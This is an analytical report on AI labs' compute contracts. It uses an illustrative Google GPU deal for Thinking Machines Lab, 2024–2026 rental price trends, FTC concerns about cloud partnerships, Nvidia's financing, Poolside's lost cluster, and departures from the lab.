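A multi-year contract gives a young lab a secure supply of chips, but the lab usually has to keep paying even if its models don't sell. The burden on Thinking Machines Lab depends on the price and length of its Google contract. Neither is public, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

### An illustrative contract

Suppose the lab promised Google $5 billion over three years and pays what Google pays SpaceX, about $8,360 a month for each chip. Over 36 months a chip costs about $301,000, so the lab gets

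$5 billion ÷ $301,000 ≈ 16,600 chips

and owes $1.67 billion a year.

The SpaceX price is probably higher than what the lab pays Google. Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice after December 2026, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026), and a customer who can leave that soon would normally pay more than one who has committed for years. If Google charged the lab half as much per chip, the lab could rent twice as many chips for the same $5 billion, or 16,600 chips for $2.5 billion.

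| Price per GPU per hour | GPUs for $5 billion over three years | Yearly cost of 16,600 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $11.46 (the SpaceX price) | 16,600 | $1.67 billion |
| $5.73 (half the SpaceX price) | 33,200 | $0.83 billion |
| $3 (the price in earlier examples) | 63,400 | $0.44 billion |

At least one other young lab has taken on a bill of this size. Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month ($1.8 billion a year) for GB300 GPUs from July 2026, according to Saleem in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*. The reported total of $6.3 billion implies a term of three and a half years.

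Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion seed round would cover the illustrative bill for 14 months if the lab spent the money on nothing else. The $5 billion it was trying to raise in November would cover the whole contract, with nothing left over. The lab doesn't publish its revenue. To cover the bill from sales alone, it would need, for example, 1,000 customers each paying $1.67 million a year.

By the earlier estimate, the gigawatt the lab plans with Nvidia would cost at least $10 billion a year, six times the illustrative bill. At that rate, the seed round would last ten weeks and a new $5 billion round would last six months. To pay for a full gigawatt, the lab would therefore need very fast sales growth or much more money from investors.

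### How rents moved in 2025 and 2026

Whether a fixed price proves a good deal depends on later rents, which have both risen and fallen sharply. When Nvidia's H100 was new and scarce, it rented for about $4.70 an hour and then for more than $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. Rents then fell until late 2025 as supply caught up.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The ranges below cover the middle half of market prices, and the contract prices assume the customer pays a quarter of the total in advance.

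| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | On-demand, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | No figure |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.70–3.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | Sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Sold out |

The rise in H100 rental prices surprised most people in the market, who had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, open-weight models and image and video generation. Higher memory chip prices also made servers more expensive, so some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters.

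Blackwell rents rose even faster. According to the venture capitalist Tunguz, they went from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in the two months to spring 2026. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Prices for the newest chips were still high in November 2026, when the median posted on-demand price for chips released since 2024 was $5.45, compared with $2.12 two years earlier, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The mix of chips and providers changed in that time, so the figures don't measure the rise for any one chip.

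A fixed price favours the customer when rents rise and the provider when they fall. A lab that rented 10,000 H100s for a year in October 2025, at the middle price of $1.70, paid

10,000 × 8,760 × ($2.35 − $1.70) ≈ $57 million

less than a lab that signed the same contract in March 2026. The opposite happened to customers who signed long contracts in early 2024. Anyone who had locked in $2.80 was paying $1.10 above the market by October 2025, or $96 million a year for 10,000 GPUs.

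Thinking Machines Lab signed its contract in the middle of the 2026 shortage. If it got a fixed price and GPU rental prices have kept rising, it did well, but it may have locked in a price near the peak. Long contracts did not always come with a discount, either. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April 2026 that, according to data from the startup Silicon Data, some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to secure chips for later.

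### What the lab gets for its promise

Assured supply was probably the best reason to sign. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. When it looked for clusters of just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked were sold out. A lab that needed thousands of linked GB300s could not count on renting them by the hour. Even OpenAI was giving up projects for lack of compute, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, whom Tunguz quotes.

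The shortage also let providers ask for larger advance payments. According to SemiAnalysis, smaller labs were signing contracts of over four years and paying more than 20% in advance, which had been unusual for such long terms. A 25% advance on the illustrative contract would be $1.25 billion, well over half of the lab's seed round. Google has not said whether it asked for an advance. Neoclouds often have to borrow against a customer's contract to buy the machines. Google has more cash, so it may have been able to offer a young lab easier terms.

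A firm contract binds the provider as well as the lab, which matters when the provider has other uses for the machines. Anthropic's original terms with SpaceX lacked that protection. Willison (2026) quotes them from SpaceX's prospectus, under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk soon described the arrangement as a six-month lease, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX later rented Anthropic more machines instead of taking them back. But a lab that might lose its cluster in three months can't safely plan a model that takes nine months to develop.

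A large contract may also help a lab raise money. Investors want evidence that a lab can train a strong model, which the lab can't produce without chips. Latent Space described founders who paid very high rents for chips during the earlier H100 shortage to train a model in time for their next funding round.

The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Researchers like having plenty of chips for their experiments, and 16,600 chips would be about 140 for each of the 120 people the lab employed in March 2026. But researchers also care about pay, colleagues and the value of their shares, and better-funded competitors can offer more chips and more money.

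### Late revenue and ageing chips

Thinking Machines Lab gives away the weights of some of its models, so customers can run them without paying the lab. It has to earn its money from Tinker and other services, which may grow more slowly than planned. If the illustrative contract is take-or-pay and revenue arrives a year late, the lab has to raise another $1.67 billion from investors.

The cost of doing so depends on what investors think of the lab by then. At a valuation of $45 billion before the new money, it would have to sell

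$1.67 billion ÷ ($45 billion + $1.67 billion) ≈ 3.6%

of the company. At $12 billion, it would have to sell 12%. A lab whose product is late will probably have a lower valuation, so it gives up the most ownership when it can least afford to.

A lab can reduce this risk by signing a contract that starts small and grows. Google negotiated lower payments to SpaceX for the months before full payments began, and the right to pay less if SpaceX delivered fewer chips than promised. A lab may also be able to rent spare machines to someone else, and SemiAnalysis had heard of customers dividing up their clusters to do this.

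Data centre space can also find new tenants quickly. OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand a data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Meta then considered leasing the site, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). But all this works only while chips are scarce. If demand for AI fell, the lab would lose customers just as other labs were trying to get rid of spare machines.

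The problem gets worse as the chips age, because Nvidia is likely to release faster ones before a three-year contract ends. If, halfway through, a competitor can rent new chips that do twice as much work per dollar, the lab will pay $2.5 billion over the remaining 18 months for work that costs the competitor $1.25 billion.

Evidence from 2026 prices is mixed on how quickly chips lose their value. Sarı found that the median price for the oldest group of GPUs fell by 40% between October 2024 and November 2026, from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. H100s have held their value much better. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price agreed two or three years earlier, and that a few were extending them to 2028. It also found that H100s could still be the cheapest choice for some training jobs.

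Once Thinking Machines Lab has Vera Rubin machines, it could use its GB300s in a similar way, by moving Tinker and small experiments to the older chips. This would limit the waste if the lab has enough of that work to fill them.

### Renting from a competitor

Google sells its own Gemini models, so Thinking Machines Lab is renting computing power from a competitor. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, published a report on three similar partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

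FTC staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for a lab to change cloud provider. Some of the difficulty is contractual, since a lab that has promised to spend money with one provider has less to spend elsewhere. The rest is technical, since the lab would have to move its data and replace services like Google's Spanner database.

Their second concern was that a cloud company could gain access to sensitive technical and business information about its partner. Anthropic similarly warned its investors about what its orders could reveal. For example, if a lab asks for several thousand more GPUs by a certain month, its provider can guess when it will start training its next large model. Google could use that knowledge when planning Gemini, although contracts normally restrict how a provider uses a customer's information. The staff also said these partnerships could leave other developers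 with less access to chips and skilled engineers.

They described possible harms but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Their findings apply only partly to Thinking Machines Lab. In all three partnerships the cloud company had invested in the lab, and some of the agreements gave the cloud company rights to be consulted or to share in revenue. Google has not announced an investment in Thinking Machines Lab, and the lab also uses another provider, Crusoe.

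Regulators have done little to change such partnerships since then. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. In the United States, attention has turned to Nvidia's deals with startups, including the inference chip designer Groq. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, without buying the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had arranged the deal to avoid an antitrust review.

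### When the supplier pays part of the bill

Nvidia may provide half of Thinking Machines Lab's next funding round. If the round were $5 billion, Nvidia's $2.5 billion would pay the illustrative Google bill for 18 months, and some of that money would in effect return to Nvidia through Google's GPU purchases. Critics of circular financing worry that such deals make demand for chips look stronger than it is, because part of the demand lasts only as long as the supplier funds it.

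The financing isn't entirely circular, because Google pays for the racks whether or not the lab succeeds. If the lab fails, Nvidia loses its investment but keeps the revenue from the chips, while Google has to rent the machines to someone else.

NVIDIA defends its support for data-centre financing by arguing that most of the capital comes from independent investors who make their own judgements, and that its own exposure is limited. It also says its chips can go to another customer if the first one drops out. That is a good answer if one lab fails during a shortage, but it would be much less reassuring if many labs cut their spending at once.

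A dollar from Nvidia buys a lab as much compute as a dollar from anyone else, but the lab risks becoming dependent on Nvidia's willingness to keep investing. Nvidia has good reasons to continue, since it sees wider use of AI as a way to secure future demand for its chips, according to 杨, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*. But it can also change its plans, as it did in August 2026 when it halved a $250 billion commitment to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* (2026). A young lab without OpenAI's many other sources of money might not survive a much smaller cut.

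### How Poolside lost its cluster

Poolside, another AI startup, found chips but couldn't pay for them in time. Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, and the entrepreneur Eiso Kant founded it in 2023 to build AI for programming, particularly for governments and defence companies. It raised $500 million in 2024 at a valuation of $3 billion.

In October 2025 Poolside, which had not yet released a model, joined CoreWeave in announcing Horizon, a two-gigawatt data centre in Texas. Poolside would develop the site, and CoreWeave would be its main tenant and fill it with Nvidia chips. The first phase was to provide 250 megawatts under a 15-year lease (Young, 2026, *Poolside Pursues New Partners for Texas Data Center Following CoreWeave Deal Breakdown*).

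Poolside could not get the project's first cluster running by CoreWeave's deadline, and the two companies ended their contract, according to the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*. CoreWeave said only that each had chosen a different path. Poolside then talked to Google about backing 400 megawatts of the project, but those talks were no longer active by April 2026.

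Poolside had also been trying to raise $2 billion, with up to half from Nvidia. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the talks, reported that they stalled because investors doubted Poolside could train models as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web later wrote that Nvidia had "committed" up to $1 billion in October 2025. The Financial Times' account is more convincing, because Poolside later told its shareholders that it had failed to raise the money in time.

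In that letter, which Latent Space quotes at length, Poolside said it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to find $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GB300 GPUs. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The sum comes to $50,000 per GPU, or less than two years' rent at $3 an hour, so it probably wasn't the full cost of a long contract. Poolside needed the cash upfront and could not simply promise to pay later.

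Poolside estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s, a range that includes the illustrative 16,600 chips, would have been enough to train a model that could rival the best of 2026. It expected the following year's best models to need a cluster more than ten times as large. Poolside was explaining its own retreat, so it may have overstated the role of compute. But if its estimate is even roughly right, a contract like the one in the illustration would keep a lab competitive for only about a year, after which the lab would need something closer to the planned gigawatt.

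In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion to license Model Factory, its software for building models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and invested $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. Bloomberg's sources confirmed the main terms, as 杨 reported, and the Wall Street Journal saw the letter to shareholders, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy*. Poolside said the deal was "not an acquisition", but Nvidia made offers to nearly as many people as had built Poolside's model. Kant had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers had worked on it.

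The three founders are staying and have not announced their new plans. An infrastructure company that Poolside spun out in January 2026 is still building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas.

Poolside's investors did very well, because the company plans to pass the $6 billion on to them. Other labs can't count on such a rescue. It isn't clear why Nvidia paid so much for a licence that lets Poolside sell the same software to others.

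A large compute commitment would also make this kind of exit less rewarding for shareholders. When a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its staff, the company normally keeps its contracts. If Thinking Machines Lab made such a deal two years into the illustrative contract, it would still owe Google $1.67 billion, which would take 28% of a $6 billion fee before shareholders received anything.

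Inflection AI went through an earlier version of this in March 2024. Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection lacked a profitable business because it had not found a way to earn enough from users of its chatbot, Pi. It was not short of money or chips in the way Poolside was, since it had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s.

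### Founders who leave

Thinking Machines Lab had lost several of its founders before it signed the April contract. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Soumith Chintala replaced Zoph as chief technology officer. More people left afterwards, and by November a third of the team had gone.

A lab with a compute commitment owes the same amount even if employees leave. With 120 employees, the illustrative bill is about $14 million per person per year. If 40 of them left and the lab didn't replace them, the bill per person would rise to $21 million, and the lab would have fewer people to think of experiments worth running. Departures can also make it harder to raise money for the bill, since many investors in a young lab are betting on its founders.

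The lab has kept working since Zoph and Metz left, releasing Inkling and introducing Inkling 2 Small, so it did not depend on them for everything. Having chips for new hires to use may also have made it easier to replace them.

But having plenty of chips is not enough to keep a team together. Musk's xAI had one of the world's largest clusters, and Saleem puts its first Colossus data centre alone at more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs in May 2026. Yet The Next Web reported that all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left within about a year. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, could at least earn money by renting the machines to Anthropic. Thinking Machines Lab rents its machines from Google, so it would probably need Google's permission to sublet them.
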